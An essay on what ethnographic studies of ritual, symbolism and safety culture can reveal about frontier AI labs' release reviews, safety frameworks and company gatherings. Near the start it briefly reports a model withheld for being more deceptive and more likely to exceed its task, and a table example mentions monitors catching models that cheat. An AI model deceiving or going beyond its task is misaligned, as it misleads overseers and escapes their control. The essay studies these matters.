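# What Ethnography of Ritual and Symbolism Can Show About Safety Culture in AI Labs

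## What ritual, symbols and safety culture mean in an AI lab

Safety culture is the shared meanings and habits through which people in an organization recognize danger and respond to it. In the companies that build the most capable AI models, much of it takes symbolic form: all-hands talks about risk, interview questions about values, public pledges, published safety policies, and formal reviews before a release. Social scientists have studied safety in nuclear plants, at NASA and in the oil industry, often by watching people at work. Their methods matter for AI because the people in a review may not be able to tell whether it can stop a model or only record approval.

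On September 28, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the version "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task.

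By some accounts, the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 went differently. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before safety testing had begun, according to a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal reprinted. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. But an OpenAI spokesperson insisted that the testing was thorough, Windows Central reported, and a member of the company's preparedness team agreed, while admitting that the schedule was tight.

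The comparison between the GPT-4o and Astra reviews is imperfect. The criticism of the GPT-4o review comes from anonymous sources, and a model that passes a hurried review may still be safe enough to release. The Astra decision also had an audience, since OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Still, an observer could well have seen the same things at both reviews, with evaluators presenting results and someone senior signing off. The reviews differed in what would have happened after a bad result. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, the difference is whether the organization has agreed beforehand that a given concern will be decisive or argues the matter afresh each time.

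A symbolic practice can strengthen a safety norm (a shared expectation about how people should act), substitute for it, or do both for different audiences. A review can strengthen a norm by giving a junior evaluator a fixed moment to object and by making managers answer in front of colleagues. It can substitute for one if everybody leaves feeling that somebody has dealt with the danger. A published policy might do both, persuading regulators to stop asking questions while giving an engineer inside the company a text to hold her boss to. Sociologists call a gap between formal policy and daily work decoupling. Contested decisions, in which the lab would lose time, money or position by keeping a safety commitment, are informative because a practice that strengthens a norm and one that replaces it produce the same result when safety and the schedule don't conflict.

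### Labs, commitments and frameworks

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Only a few companies do this. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI concerns only a "small number of providers of the most advanced models."

A safety commitment is a stated promise about what a lab will or will not do to limit the dangers of its models. Some commitments are broad, such as the voluntary ones on independent safety testing and public transparency that leading companies had made before the GPT-4o launch, as a White House spokeswoman pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Others concern a single model. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest model, and its chief executive, Dario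 Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Saying he "could" extend it is a weaker commitment than saying he "will", and assessing commitments depends largely on noticing such differences in wording.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies that sign the EU code promise to adopt a framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must keep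 the model off the market, restrict it or recall it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. The company itself sets the criteria and decides whether they are met. Jackson objects to this in the Astra case, saying that the decision looked right but that a private company should not be the one making it.

### Ritual, routine and publicity

A symbol is anything that has a meaning for a group beyond its immediate use. A symbolic practice is any act, object, text or story that expresses what a group values, whether or not it also has a practical effect. Ritual is a narrower term for a repeated, patterned collective act whose meaning to the participants goes beyond its practical result. For example, a graduation ceremony means more to most families than receiving the diploma, which the university could mail.

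Like rituals, routines repeat and follow a pattern, but people judge them by their output. If a script took over the nightly backup of a lab's code, no engineer would feel the team had lost anything. A release review can be both routine and ritual. It produces a decision, and it also shows everyone present who has the right to say no and whether senior people think safety is worth an afternoon of their time.

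Publicity is meant for outsiders and requires nothing of most employees. A blog post about a company's devotion to safety is publicity when it is published. If staff later quote it to one another in a dispute over a launch date, it also becomes a symbol inside the company. Whether something is publicity, a symbol or both depends on how people use it, which is hard to tell from its content alone.

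Ethnography is research based on long, first-hand observation of a group, combined with interviews and documents. An ethnographer stays long enough to see ordinary weeks as well as dramatic ones, and compares what people do with what they say and write.

In everyday speech, "ritual" often means an empty gesture, and some AI researchers use it that way. Kroll and colleagues criticize "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals," by which they mean auditing and documentation that developers carry out without considering how it leads to safe outcomes. They may be right about many of these practices, but their usage treats rituals as empty by definition. In the anthropological sense, a ritual can be sincere, effective, both or neither. For example, evaluators may sincerely believe in a review that tests for the wrong danger. An executive may also set up a review purely for show, but engineers may take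 it seriously and use it to block a release.

Sincerity and effect do influence each other. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which groups appointed a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to disagree. This had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or when the others saw it as a procedural exercise. A lab that writes an official critic into its release process could have the same problem.

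### Three ideas of safety culture

In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) traced the short history of the phrase "safety culture". She found no uses before 1980, about 570 in the decade before 2000, and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. In the professional literature, it first appeared in a 1986 International Atomic Energy Agency report on the Chernobyl accident. People then used it repeatedly after other disasters, both to explain what had gone wrong and to say what should change. Silbey connects its rise to the retreat of regulation, unions and liability law, which had once spread responsibility for industrial harm. She calls this an affinity, meaning that the two vary together without one necessarily causing the other, and counts of a phrase could not support a much stronger claim. Her division of what people mean by the phrase into three ideas is better supported.

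**Culture as attitude.** On this view, safety culture is the values, beliefs and habits of individuals, and these cause safe or unsafe outcomes. Surveys are the natural way to study it. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code, one indicator for the measure on "healthy risk culture" is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know the channels for doing so.

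Silbey objects that this approach often leaves out the mechanism by which attitudes produce safety, and that adding up individual answers does not capture something that exists between people. Her best evidence is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's own inquiry used interviews and surveys at five plants, found that attitudes to safety varied, and concluded that its process safety was damaged. It named worker fatigue as a root cause, but workers were also tired at the other plants, including those without a major accident. An independent panel looked higher in the company and found underfunded plants and a policy of meeting production targets through routine overtime instead of hiring. BP had also been tracking individual injuries, such as slips and falls, and because those figures were improving, it wrongly believed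 that it was controlling the risk of an explosion. A survey could still help an AI lab find out whether its evaluators were afraid to speak, which it would want to know, but it would not show who had set the deadline they were working to.

In the **engineered organization** view of culture, good design can produce a safety culture. This view comes from research on high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. Researchers credited backup systems, extensive training, constant learning, and letting the people on the spot make decisions for the low accident rates. The matching way to study culture is an audit, in which an outsider checks whether the right structures exist and work.

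Silbey answers that plenty of organizations have these features and still have accidents. When that happens, she argues, the theory's supporters blame poor management or change the definition of success. Early versions of the theory left no place for learning by trial and error, and later ones praised it. She relies heavily on the political scientist Scott Sagan's archival study of American nuclear weapons. The United States routinely flew bombers carrying nuclear weapons as a backup, so that it could retaliate under any circumstances. In January 1968 one crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland with four bombs aboard, and their conventional explosives went off and scattered radioactive debris. The extra layer of protection had caused the accident, though the episode does not count wholly against engineering, since the bombs' design prevented a nuclear explosion. Sagan's other finding is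 harder to reconcile with the theory. Rivalry between military groups and fear of publicity led officers to hide information about near misses, so the organization did not learn from them.

AI governance has adopted the audit approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures, full of blame and denial, to "generative" ones, and tells auditors to ask whether a company actively looks for hidden faults, beyond having written policies. An easier method is to score the documents themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on risk culture, and 8 of them got 10% or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA came first with 75%, for passages about interviewing engineering teams and running regular safety drills. xAI received 50%, partly for saying that it might survey its employees. Because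 these scores are based on wording, a low one could reflect a weak culture or just a terse document.

Silbey's larger complaint is that both ideas hide power, group interests, conflict and inequality. The literature promoting safety culture hardly ever mentions these, she writes. It assumes that since everyone benefits from safety, everyone wants it in the same way. But managers and workers do not benefit equally, and managers control the budget and the schedule. People low in the hierarchy often have critical information but cannot get their superiors to believe it. Once "culture" becomes the explanation for an accident, responsibility tends to fall on those with the least authority. In the GPT-4o case, an attitude survey would have recorded how much the testers said they cared about safety. A researcher following Silbey's approach would ask who set the launch date and whether a tester could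 have moved it.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University similarly described safety as a social construct, an agreed level of acceptable risk. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society added that power can determine that level and who bears the risk.

**Culture as emergent and indeterminate.** Silbey favors the idea that culture emerges from what people do every day and also shapes what they can notice and which actions seem reasonable to them. It is indeterminate because the same rule or meeting can have different effects in different places, so nobody can install a culture and count on the result. One of her examples is an oil field in the Guadalupe Dunes in California, which leaked for 38 years. The responsible agencies had categories and equipment for sudden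 spills but not for slow leaks, so for decades the leak counted as normal. When oil appeared in the ocean, they declared an emergency and used emergency methods that did not suit the problem. Sociologists use a related term, normalization of deviance, for how warning signs come to seem normal when no disaster follows.

Silbey criticizes the confidence with which people prescribe safety culture as a way to prevent accidents, but she does not conclude that managers can do nothing. She wants research on how competing interests inside an organization could check one another. Kroll and colleagues, who adopt her argument for AI, also cite studies in which team training substantially improved safety by helping operators get past hierarchy and rigidly assigned roles. They add that a junior person's objection will stand only if the organization has decided to accept a short-term loss.

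Fieldwork suits this third idea. Silbey points to the anthropologist Constance Perin, whose close study of nuclear plants identified moments when knowledge passed unexpectedly from one group to another, or when an outsider saw a routine afresh. In a frontier lab, a fieldworker could similarly follow one worrying test result from the evaluator who found it to the person who could delay the release, and see where people took it more or less seriously along the way. Under the EU code, a healthy company acts appropriately on internal reports, and this is almost the only way to find out whether one does. But a fieldworker needs the company's permission and may spend a year with one or two teams, while a survey can reach the whole company in a day.

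## What ethnographers have learned inside laboratories

Social scientists have done this kind of fieldwork in laboratories since the 1970s. Most wanted to know how scientists come to agree on a result, how newcomers learn the trade, and what people leave out when they describe their own jobs. Their subject was usually not safety, but these questions also matter in a frontier lab, where the decision to release a model rests partly on test results.

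### How a claim becomes a fact

In October 1975, a young French philosopher, Bruno Latour, arrived at the Salk Institute in California, where Roger Guillemin's group was studying brain hormones. By his own account, he knew no science and spoke poor English. He stayed until August 1977. A senior scientist gave him an office, access to most discussions and to the group's archives, and a part-time job as a technician. Everyone knew he was taking notes, and he discussed his early drafts with the people they described.

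In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) treat the group they studied as a producer of written claims. They divided its budget by its output of papers and got a cost of $60,000 per paper in 1975 and $30,000 in 1976. The scientists hoped their papers would change how colleagues worded a claim. Latour and Woolgar sorted statements into five types, which the table shows with invented examples from an AI lab.

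| Type | How people state the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As a guess, often in private or at the end of a paper | Perhaps the monitor would catch a model that cheats. |
| 2 | With comments on how good the evidence is | There is some evidence that the monitor catches cheating, but few tests cover long tasks. |
| 3 | With a source | The March evaluation reported that the monitor catches cheating. |
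| 4 | As a plain fact, as in a textbook | The monitor catches cheating. |
| 5 | Not at all, because everyone assumes it | The release plan relies on the monitor, and nobody brings it up. |

The group put much of its effort into getting other scientists to drop the qualifications. Latour and Woolgar tracked one of the group's papers, which others cited 62 times between 1974 and 1977. In 31 cases the citing scientists used its conclusion as a fact, and only one paper raised doubts about a test behind it. The scale can't be applied mechanically, because adding a source can make a claim look better supported or remind readers that somebody merely said it. Latour and Woolgar admit that only the context shows which.

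Their best evidence for the value of observing work as it happens concerns a researcher they call Spencer. He discovered that bombesin, a small protein first isolated from frogs, had a surprisingly large effect on the body temperature of rats kept in the cold. When asked why he had tried this, he said he had wanted a good test of effects on the nervous system, had been unhappy with several others, and had then read a paper that measured temperature after giving rats a substance with similar effects. Two months later he called it a "logical idea" that followed from the importance of temperature control in frogs. The article he sent to *Science* also presented the link as a deduction. An interviewer who arrived after those two months would have recorded the logical version, which Spencer would have given in good faith.

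Interviews can still recover a lot. Latour and Woolgar also heard a story about a scientist, "Slovik", whose laboratory test worked in some cities but not in others. In the story, he had the idea one day that selenium in the water was to blame. Because they distrusted this neat version, they asked around and pieced together a different one. The university required graduate students to take a course outside their field, so one of Slovik's students had studied selenium. She told an informal seminar, which Slovik attended, that someone had linked selenium levels in local water to certain cancers.

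People gave most public accounts of the GPT-4o review after the launch, when they already knew how it had turned out and what others thought of it. A fieldworker tracing a test result through that review could have recorded where people dropped its caveats.

Latour and Woolgar go further and argue that social processes construct scientific facts. Jonas Salk, the institute's founder, wrote in the book's introduction that he had doubts about this way of thinking, though he wanted more outsiders to watch scientists at work. The practical lesson does not depend on the philosophy, because someone who believes that bombesin's effect on rats existed before anyone found it can still accept that Spencer's memory of finding it changed.

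### What newcomers learn and what counts as evidence

The anthropologist Sharon Traweek spent years among particle physicists, mainly at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and at KEK, a Japanese laboratory. Her 1988 book *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* describes how a student becomes a physicist. Undergraduates read textbooks that present physics as the work of a few heroes. Graduate students learn to be patient and careful with equipment. Postdocs, who have a few years to win a permanent job, have to work out that they now need to make a name for themselves as well as be diligent. They pick up much of this from gossip about whose data are good and whose career is in trouble.

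Few physicists would have mentioned any of this in an interview about how physics works. They saw their field as untouched by culture, a belief Traweek called a "culture of no culture". She could see the culture because she watched people at different career stages and in two countries, where physicists organized their groups differently but had similar ideas about what physics was. A new evaluator at a frontier lab probably learns in much the same way how much doubt is wise to express about a test result, and the staff handbook is unlikely to cover it.

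Fields also differ in what they count as a good result. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina describes her long comparison of physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with molecular biologists in Germany. The physicists spent much of their time studying their own detector, including its noise, its blind spots and the errors it could introduce. To them, a measurement meant little without an estimate of its error. When a procedure failed, the biologists she observed often changed something and tried again until it worked, without investigating why it had failed.

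Both approaches produce good science, and each seems like common sense to the people who use it, so an interviewer who asked either group about its standards might be told only that it is careful. The difference matters more when the result is a claim about danger. A team that keeps adjusting a safeguard until it passes a test knows that it passes, but may not know why the earlier versions failed or whether the cause is gone.

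There is a little evidence about what AI safety researchers accept as support for a claim. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. Ten papers coded by one person can't establish how common such checks are, but they suggest that checks are not routine. They also can't show what standards companies apply internally, where the evidence behind a release often stays unpublished.

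### What AI builders counted as work

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the builders of expert systems in AI laboratories from the mid-1980s until shortly before her death in 1997. Expert systems were programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Forsythe was a participant observer who attended meetings and spent ordinary days in the laboratories. She also knew the field from home, since her parents were computer scientists. Her essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us* examine what the builders assumed about knowledge and about the people who would use their software.

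*The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) reported that builders of expert systems counted writing code and solving technical problems as "work". They mostly excluded meetings, keeping the machines running and the many small dealings that held a project together, although these took up much of the day. They were similarly selective in capturing an expert's knowledge. They usually interviewed the expert and turned the answers into rules, and seldom watched the expert on the job. The resulting systems lacked much of what experts did without thinking, and they could fail badly on cases just beyond their rules.

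The builders saw their programs' brittleness as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought it came partly from their own unspoken assumptions. She could not show how much, since a program made only of rules might have been brittle however the builders gathered the rules. The volume of her essays reprints a published response to her argument, along with her reply. Still, the builders had got an incomplete picture of people's work by relying on those people's own descriptions of it, and a researcher who only interviewed the builders would have made the same mistake about them.

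Safety in a frontier lab may depend on tasks that nobody would list, such as chasing a team for a missing test or explaining to a product manager what a vague sentence in the safety framework requires. The best study of such tasks comes from university science.

### Who makes safety rules work

In 1999 inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency spent five days at a leading research university and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Nearly all were minor, and the university had no history of spills or toxic releases. The inspectors' main concern was that nobody could say who was responsible for what. In a 2001 settlement the university promised to build a management system for its laboratories, with manuals, training, checklists, inspections and a database.

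Susan Silbey and a team of ethnographers followed the system from 2001 to 2007 at a university they call "Eastern". Some team members sat in the committees that were designing the system, while others worked in laboratories and waited for it to arrive. *Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey 2019) reports that they observed more than twenty laboratories for at least three months each and attended most of the meetings between the university's lawyers and the EPA's. They compared notes every week, which makes it easier for others to trace a conclusion back to what somebody saw. *What Is the Place of Safety in Science?*, Silbey's project statement, also proposed to test whether teams produce more reliable fieldwork than people working alone.

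The new system depended on people with little power. Each department had its own safety coordinator or shared one with another. The coordinators knew laboratories but were not experts on radiation, toxins or chemical waste. Most of the university's specialists in those hazards ignored them. The specialists had seen many reforms come and go, and one laughed that "we just need to duck." The documents the specialists wrote were not much help either. Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, quote a checklist question about whether researchers stored chemicals "appropriately when not in use". There was no definition of "appropriately", and no guidance on whether a bottle counted as "not in use" after five minutes or several hours.

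Even an empty corridor was hard to define. City rules required clear exits and main corridors, but the real corridors held bicycles, freezers and running experiments. Scientists were nervous because a city inspector had recently emptied a building until he was satisfied. When one coordinator asked a specialist how many feet had to be clear, the specialist would not give a number because he judged each corridor separately, from experience.

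The coordinators took longer to find out what scientists could pour down the sink. Many scientists believed that the drains led to a treatment system, which one coordinator described as "alchemy in the basement." The specialists gave conflicting advice, so the coordinators asked scientists, staff at other universities, a spouse who knew about bleach, and a contact in the department that ran the buildings. They learned that the belief had once been true in some places. One old building had its own treatment facility, and a group of buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralized acid. Forty years of renovation had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who moved to new buildings kept their old habits and taught them to their students.

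If the team had only interviewed scientists, it would have heard them say sincerely that the waste was treated, and a review of the rules would have found nothing about tanks. Someone had to compare what people were pouring with where the pipes went.

The coordinators finally got the university to put a sticker above laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of substances that may go down the drain. Everything else goes into bottles for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory and that this one would send the contractor more waste than necessary. The coordinators agreed that the rule was imperfect, but they wanted one that people would follow, and they could make exceptions where a laboratory had working equipment. Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. The coordinators learned how people, rules and buildings depended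 on one another, and used that knowledge to keep practice close to the law without expecting the two to match exactly.

They identify three conditions that made the collaboration possible. Outside inspectors were coming back, so the university had to have something to show them. The coordinators had a lot of unscheduled time. Their superiors also left them alone, so they could question anyone about anything and argue with the head of the safety office. In its final inspection, the EPA declared the university compliant and lifted the settlement. Senior managers never noticed the collaboration behind this result. They praised a few coordinators as exceptionally talented individuals, although the group had worked out the answers together.

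Huising and Silbey call the three conditions necessary, but a study of one university cannot establish that. Eastern was also wealthy and committed to the reform, so a reluctant organization might have turned out differently. The study measures compliance rather than harm, and because the university had caused no spills before the reform, the team could hardly show a reduction afterwards. The fieldwork does show convincingly how the system came to have any effect on the laboratories, and that the people at the top were wrong about how it worked.

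The clearest difference in how laboratories responded was between biologists and chemists, although the two departments had similar hazards, occupied neighboring buildings and together produced about 70% of the campus's hazardous waste. The team had expected responses to depend on how dangerous a laboratory's work was, how its leaders ran it and how well its members had behaved in the past. Silbey found that biologists treated the rules as an outside demand that took time from research. At one meeting a biologist asked why they couldn't just say no, and the room laughed. Chemists said they already did safety, and did it better, because it was part of chemistry. One told a biologist, "We can't be scientists in one way and environmental citizens in another."

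Their views shaped what each department asked for. The biologists wanted a coordinator with the authority of the central administration, because they doubted that a junior colleague could tell a senior professor that his laboratory was dangerous. The chemists refused an outsider. They already ran their own unannounced inspections twice a year, with a professor and a graduate student visiting each research group. Every department eventually got both an internal coordinator and a partner in the central office, and biology and chemistry both complied. Silbey traces the difference between the two to chemistry's long experience with fire and fumes, to the permanent staff who could take over safety work in biology laboratories, and to how the two fields run experiments. She adds that some individuals in each department did not fit the pattern.

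In the previous section's terms, the chemists seem to have had a safety norm of their own, while the biologists had accepted an arrangement that let them leave safety to someone else. An inspection record would show both groups as compliant, and Silbey's account doesn't directly show what each did when a rule conflicted with an experiment and no inspector was due. A frontier lab could have the same split, with one model-training team treating safety as part of the engineering and another treating it as some other team's paperwork. Eastern's experience also suggests looking for whoever does the coordinators' job and asking whether they have time to do it, since spare time is likely to be scarce in a company racing to release a model.

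### How little fieldwork covers frontier labs

Ethnographers have continued to study AI since Forsythe, though mostly outside the companies that build the most capable models. Florian Jaton, a Swiss sociologist, spent more than two years in a university laboratory that designed image-processing algorithms. He learned to program, joined a project, and published *The Constitution of Algorithms* in 2021. Before the group could build an algorithm to find the important parts of a picture, it had to assemble a "ground truth", a set of pictures with the right answers marked. The researchers argued over which pictures to include and what "important" meant, and they paid online workers to mark the pictures. This set determined much of what the algorithm could be good at, although a reader of the finished paper would mostly see mathematics.

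Safety evaluations also have answer keys, because someone at a frontier lab decides which tasks stand for a dangerous ability and which responses count as deception. Jaton's study is a good model for observing those decisions, but the group he studied was small and academic, and no product launch depended on its results.

In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities recruit people, teach them to see certain risks as urgent and produce research that supports this view. Many members go on to work in AI companies, so the article helps explain which convictions they bring with them. It can't show what happens to those convictions when a manager wants to release a product quickly.

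There is plenty of research inside the technology industry, but most of it relies on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 that involved people working on AI in companies. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and just three reported contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks questions on the spot. The review covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, and it is about industry in general rather than frontier labs.

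Deng and colleagues report progress in their review. In the early studies, checks for unfair results often depended on one motivated employee, while later studies describe specialist jobs and regular procedures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But the review also cites research in which people who recognized these values did not always give them priority in daily work. Interviews are a good way to find out whether people recognize a value, but researchers have to be present to see how people act on it when they are busy. The reviewers call for more ethnographic studies and more studies that follow organizations over time.

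AI safety researchers study people even less often. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers they counted as safety research, 94% relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. Roughly 10% of AI ethics papers studied people. These figures cover any study of people, such as a test of how users respond to a chatbot, and not just fieldwork in laboratories.

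Silva and Oduro's count could have missed relevant ethnographies. They classified papers from titles and abstracts, and they covered conferences where computer scientists publish, while ethnographers tend to write books and articles for social science journals. A survey like this one would not have included *Laboratory Life*, a study still under way, or one that a company had allowed on condition of secrecy. So neither the count nor the review rules out an ethnography of a frontier lab. They show that fieldwork of this kind is rare in the two bodies of research most likely to inform AI companies and their regulators. Secrecy must be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, since the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson managed to study the scientists who design American nuclear weapons.

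## How gatherings, hiring and founding stories spread a safety norm

Gusterson called his book about the weapons designers *Nuclear Rites* (1996) partly because he thought bomb tests did for them some of what ritual does elsewhere. AI labs have ceremonies too. Anthropic's chief executive addresses the whole company every two weeks, and its interviewers have asked applicants how they would feel if the company gave up on AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. OpenAI's chief scientist once burned a wooden figure at a retreat for the company's leaders.

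Social scientists can explain fairly well how such occasions attach people to a group, but it is harder to say what people become attached to. Staff could come away more cautious about dangerous models, more devoted to the company's mission, more loyal to one another, or more certain that their company should lead the field. Labs tend to describe all of these in terms of safety, so they are easy to confuse until someone has to decide whether to delay a model.

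### How taking part binds people

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim set out the classic account of how gatherings affect people in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912). He never went to Australia and relied on other people's reports of Aboriginal societies there. The reports described small groups that spent much of the year apart, hunting and gathering, and came together from time to time for ceremonies that could last for days. Being in a crowd excited people, and each person's shouting and dancing excited the rest. Durkheim called this shared excitement collective effervescence. People felt that a power larger than themselves had taken hold of them. Durkheim thought this power was real and came from the group, but that people credited it to the emblem at the center of the ceremony, usually an animal or plant that stood for their clan. The emblem could bring back some of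 the feeling after they went home, but the feeling faded, so they had to meet again. Later anthropologists faulted his reading of the Australian evidence, but many of them kept the mechanism he described.

The American anthropologist Roy Rappaport argued in *Ritual and Religion in the Making of Humanity* (1999) that people who take part in a ritual publicly accept the rules it expresses, whatever they privately believe or feel. Among the Maring of New Guinea, whom he had studied in the 1960s, men who danced at another group's festival were pledging to fight beside their hosts in the next war. A dancer may have had doubts, but everyone had seen him make the pledge. Rappaport did not think that acceptance guarantees obedience. A man can take part in a ceremony that forbids theft and still steal the next day, but the people who saw him accept the rule can hold him to it.

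On this account, a cynical engineer can strengthen a safety norm by going along with a ceremony, as long as the ceremony expresses a rule specific enough to break, such as "We don't release a model until the evaluators have finished." "We take safety seriously" is too vague, since almost any decision is compatible with it.

In *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), the sociologist Randall Collins turned Durkheim's idea into a model that researchers can apply to ordinary meetings. The model starts with people who are physically together and know who belongs and who doesn't. They share a mood and pay attention to the same thing, and each can see that the others are paying attention too. Attention and mood then strengthen each other as people fall into a common rhythm of talk, laughter or applause. If this goes well, people feel solidarity, leave with more confidence and energy, treat certain symbols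 as the group's own, and become angry at anyone who disrespects those symbols.

Collins expected many official ceremonies to leave people unmoved, and he thought people who take orders during an encounter usually leave with less energy than those who give them. He also doubted that people who take part from a distance feel as much as those in the room. A fieldworker can look for nearly all of this by noting who laughs, who is answering email, and whether anyone repeats the speaker's phrases the next day. A dull meeting would fail by Collins's standard, but it could still succeed by Rappaport's if people had stood up and agreed to something.

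### What companies' rites do besides their stated purpose

In *Studying Organizational Cultures Through Rites and Ceremonials* (1984), Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer sorted workplace ceremonies into six kinds. For each kind, they listed the effect it openly aims for and less obvious effects that the organizers may not intend.

| Rite | Trice and Beyer's example | Intended effect | Unintended effects |
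|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Army induction and basic training | Eases people into a new role | Keeps the role much as it was before they came |
| Degradation | Firing and replacing a top executive | Removes someone's identity and power | Admits that there is a problem; redraws the line between members and outsiders |
| Enhancement | Mary Kay's award seminars for its cosmetics sellers | Raises someone's standing | Spreads good news about the company and lets it share the credit |
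| Renewal | Programs to improve how an organization works | Repairs the organization | Reassures people that someone is acting; can disguise or postpone the real problem; strengthens those already in charge |
| Conflict reduction | Collective bargaining | Reduces hostility | Draws attention away from solving the underlying problem |
| Integration | The office Christmas party | Revives common feeling | Relaxes the rules for an evening, which confirms them for the rest of the year |

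Rites of renewal best match the worry that a practice might take the place of safety. After a bad incident, a lab might hold a safety week that reassures everyone but doesn't change the launch schedule. Trice and Beyer built their typology from examples and did not measure how often each effect occurs, however, so the table is more useful as a list of things to check than as a set of predictions.

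The typology also doesn't tie any rite to a particular value. Erhardt, Martin-Rios and Heckscher (2016), in *Am I doing the right thing?*, studied four restaurants in an American college town, using 52 interviews and 20 observations. They described eight workplace rituals, which supported comradeship in one restaurant and creativity, competition or efficiency in others, depending on what the owner cared about. The study could hardly have found a ritual that failed, because Erhardt and colleagues counted a practice as a ritual only if it created unity around a shared value. They warn that staff can have values of their own, such as partying after work, that undermine the owner's. In an AI lab, newcomers might learn more about what the lab values from the cheering when a new model beats a rival's score than from a speech about risk.

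### Two tests of the theory

In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues tested whether intense rituals make people more generous. They studied a Hindu festival in Mauritius where some devotees pierce their skin with needles and skewers and carry heavy structures to a temple. The researchers paid people 200 rupees to answer questions, then let them privately donate part of the money to the temple. People who had just attended an evening of collective prayer gave about 80 rupees on average. Those who had gone through the ordeal gave about 130, and those who had walked alongside without being pierced gave about 160. People who reported more pain also tended to give more.

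Fewer than a hundred people took part, and nobody assigned them to prayer or piercing, so the more devout may have chosen the harder ritual. The money also went to the temple. The experiment therefore supports a link between an intense ritual and giving to the institution behind it, but does not show that the ritual made people more careful or honest. An all-hands talk is more like the prayer evening than the procession, since the audience gives up nothing.

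In *When Novel Rituals Lead to Intergroup Bias* (2017), Nicholas Hobson and colleagues tested rituals that had no tradition or belief behind them, using invented sequences of meaningless gestures. They divided volunteers into groups on a trivial basis, such as how they had estimated the number of dots in a picture, and measured how they treated members of each group, for example by letting them trust a partner with money. In three of the four experiments, volunteers practiced the gestures daily at home for a week, which produced a modest bias in favor of their own group. In the remaining experiment, whose plan the researchers had registered in advance, volunteers performed the gestures only once and there was no effect. The researchers called their evidence mixed and concluded that a new ritual has to be elaborate and repeated to produce this bias.

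If the finding carries over to workplaces, a talk every two weeks should matter more than a memorable retreat. But staff who learn together at these talks that they are the careful ones may start to discount warnings from regulators, outside testers and researchers at rival labs. A lab needs those warnings most when its own staff agree with one another. However, practicing gestures with strangers for a week is very different from working with colleagues for years, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment in an AI lab.

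### Anthropic's fortnightly talks

Dario Amodei described his talks on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Every two weeks he speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document about the company's models and products, the rest of the industry, and geopolitics, and then answers questions. Employees call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he tried to resist because it made him sound as if he had been "smoking peyote". A large part of the company attends, some by video. He also writes frequently on the company's Slack, often in reply to concerns from staff surveys. He estimated that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on the company's culture.

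The talks have much of what Collins's model requires. They are frequent, everyone attends to the same person, and only insiders are present. Amodei also speaks more frankly to employees than he would in public, where he thinks many people interpret what he says in bad faith. This frankness can build trust, and it reminds employees that they are insiders. Under Collins's theory, the effect should be weaker for people watching by video, and the most energized person in the room may well be the speaker.

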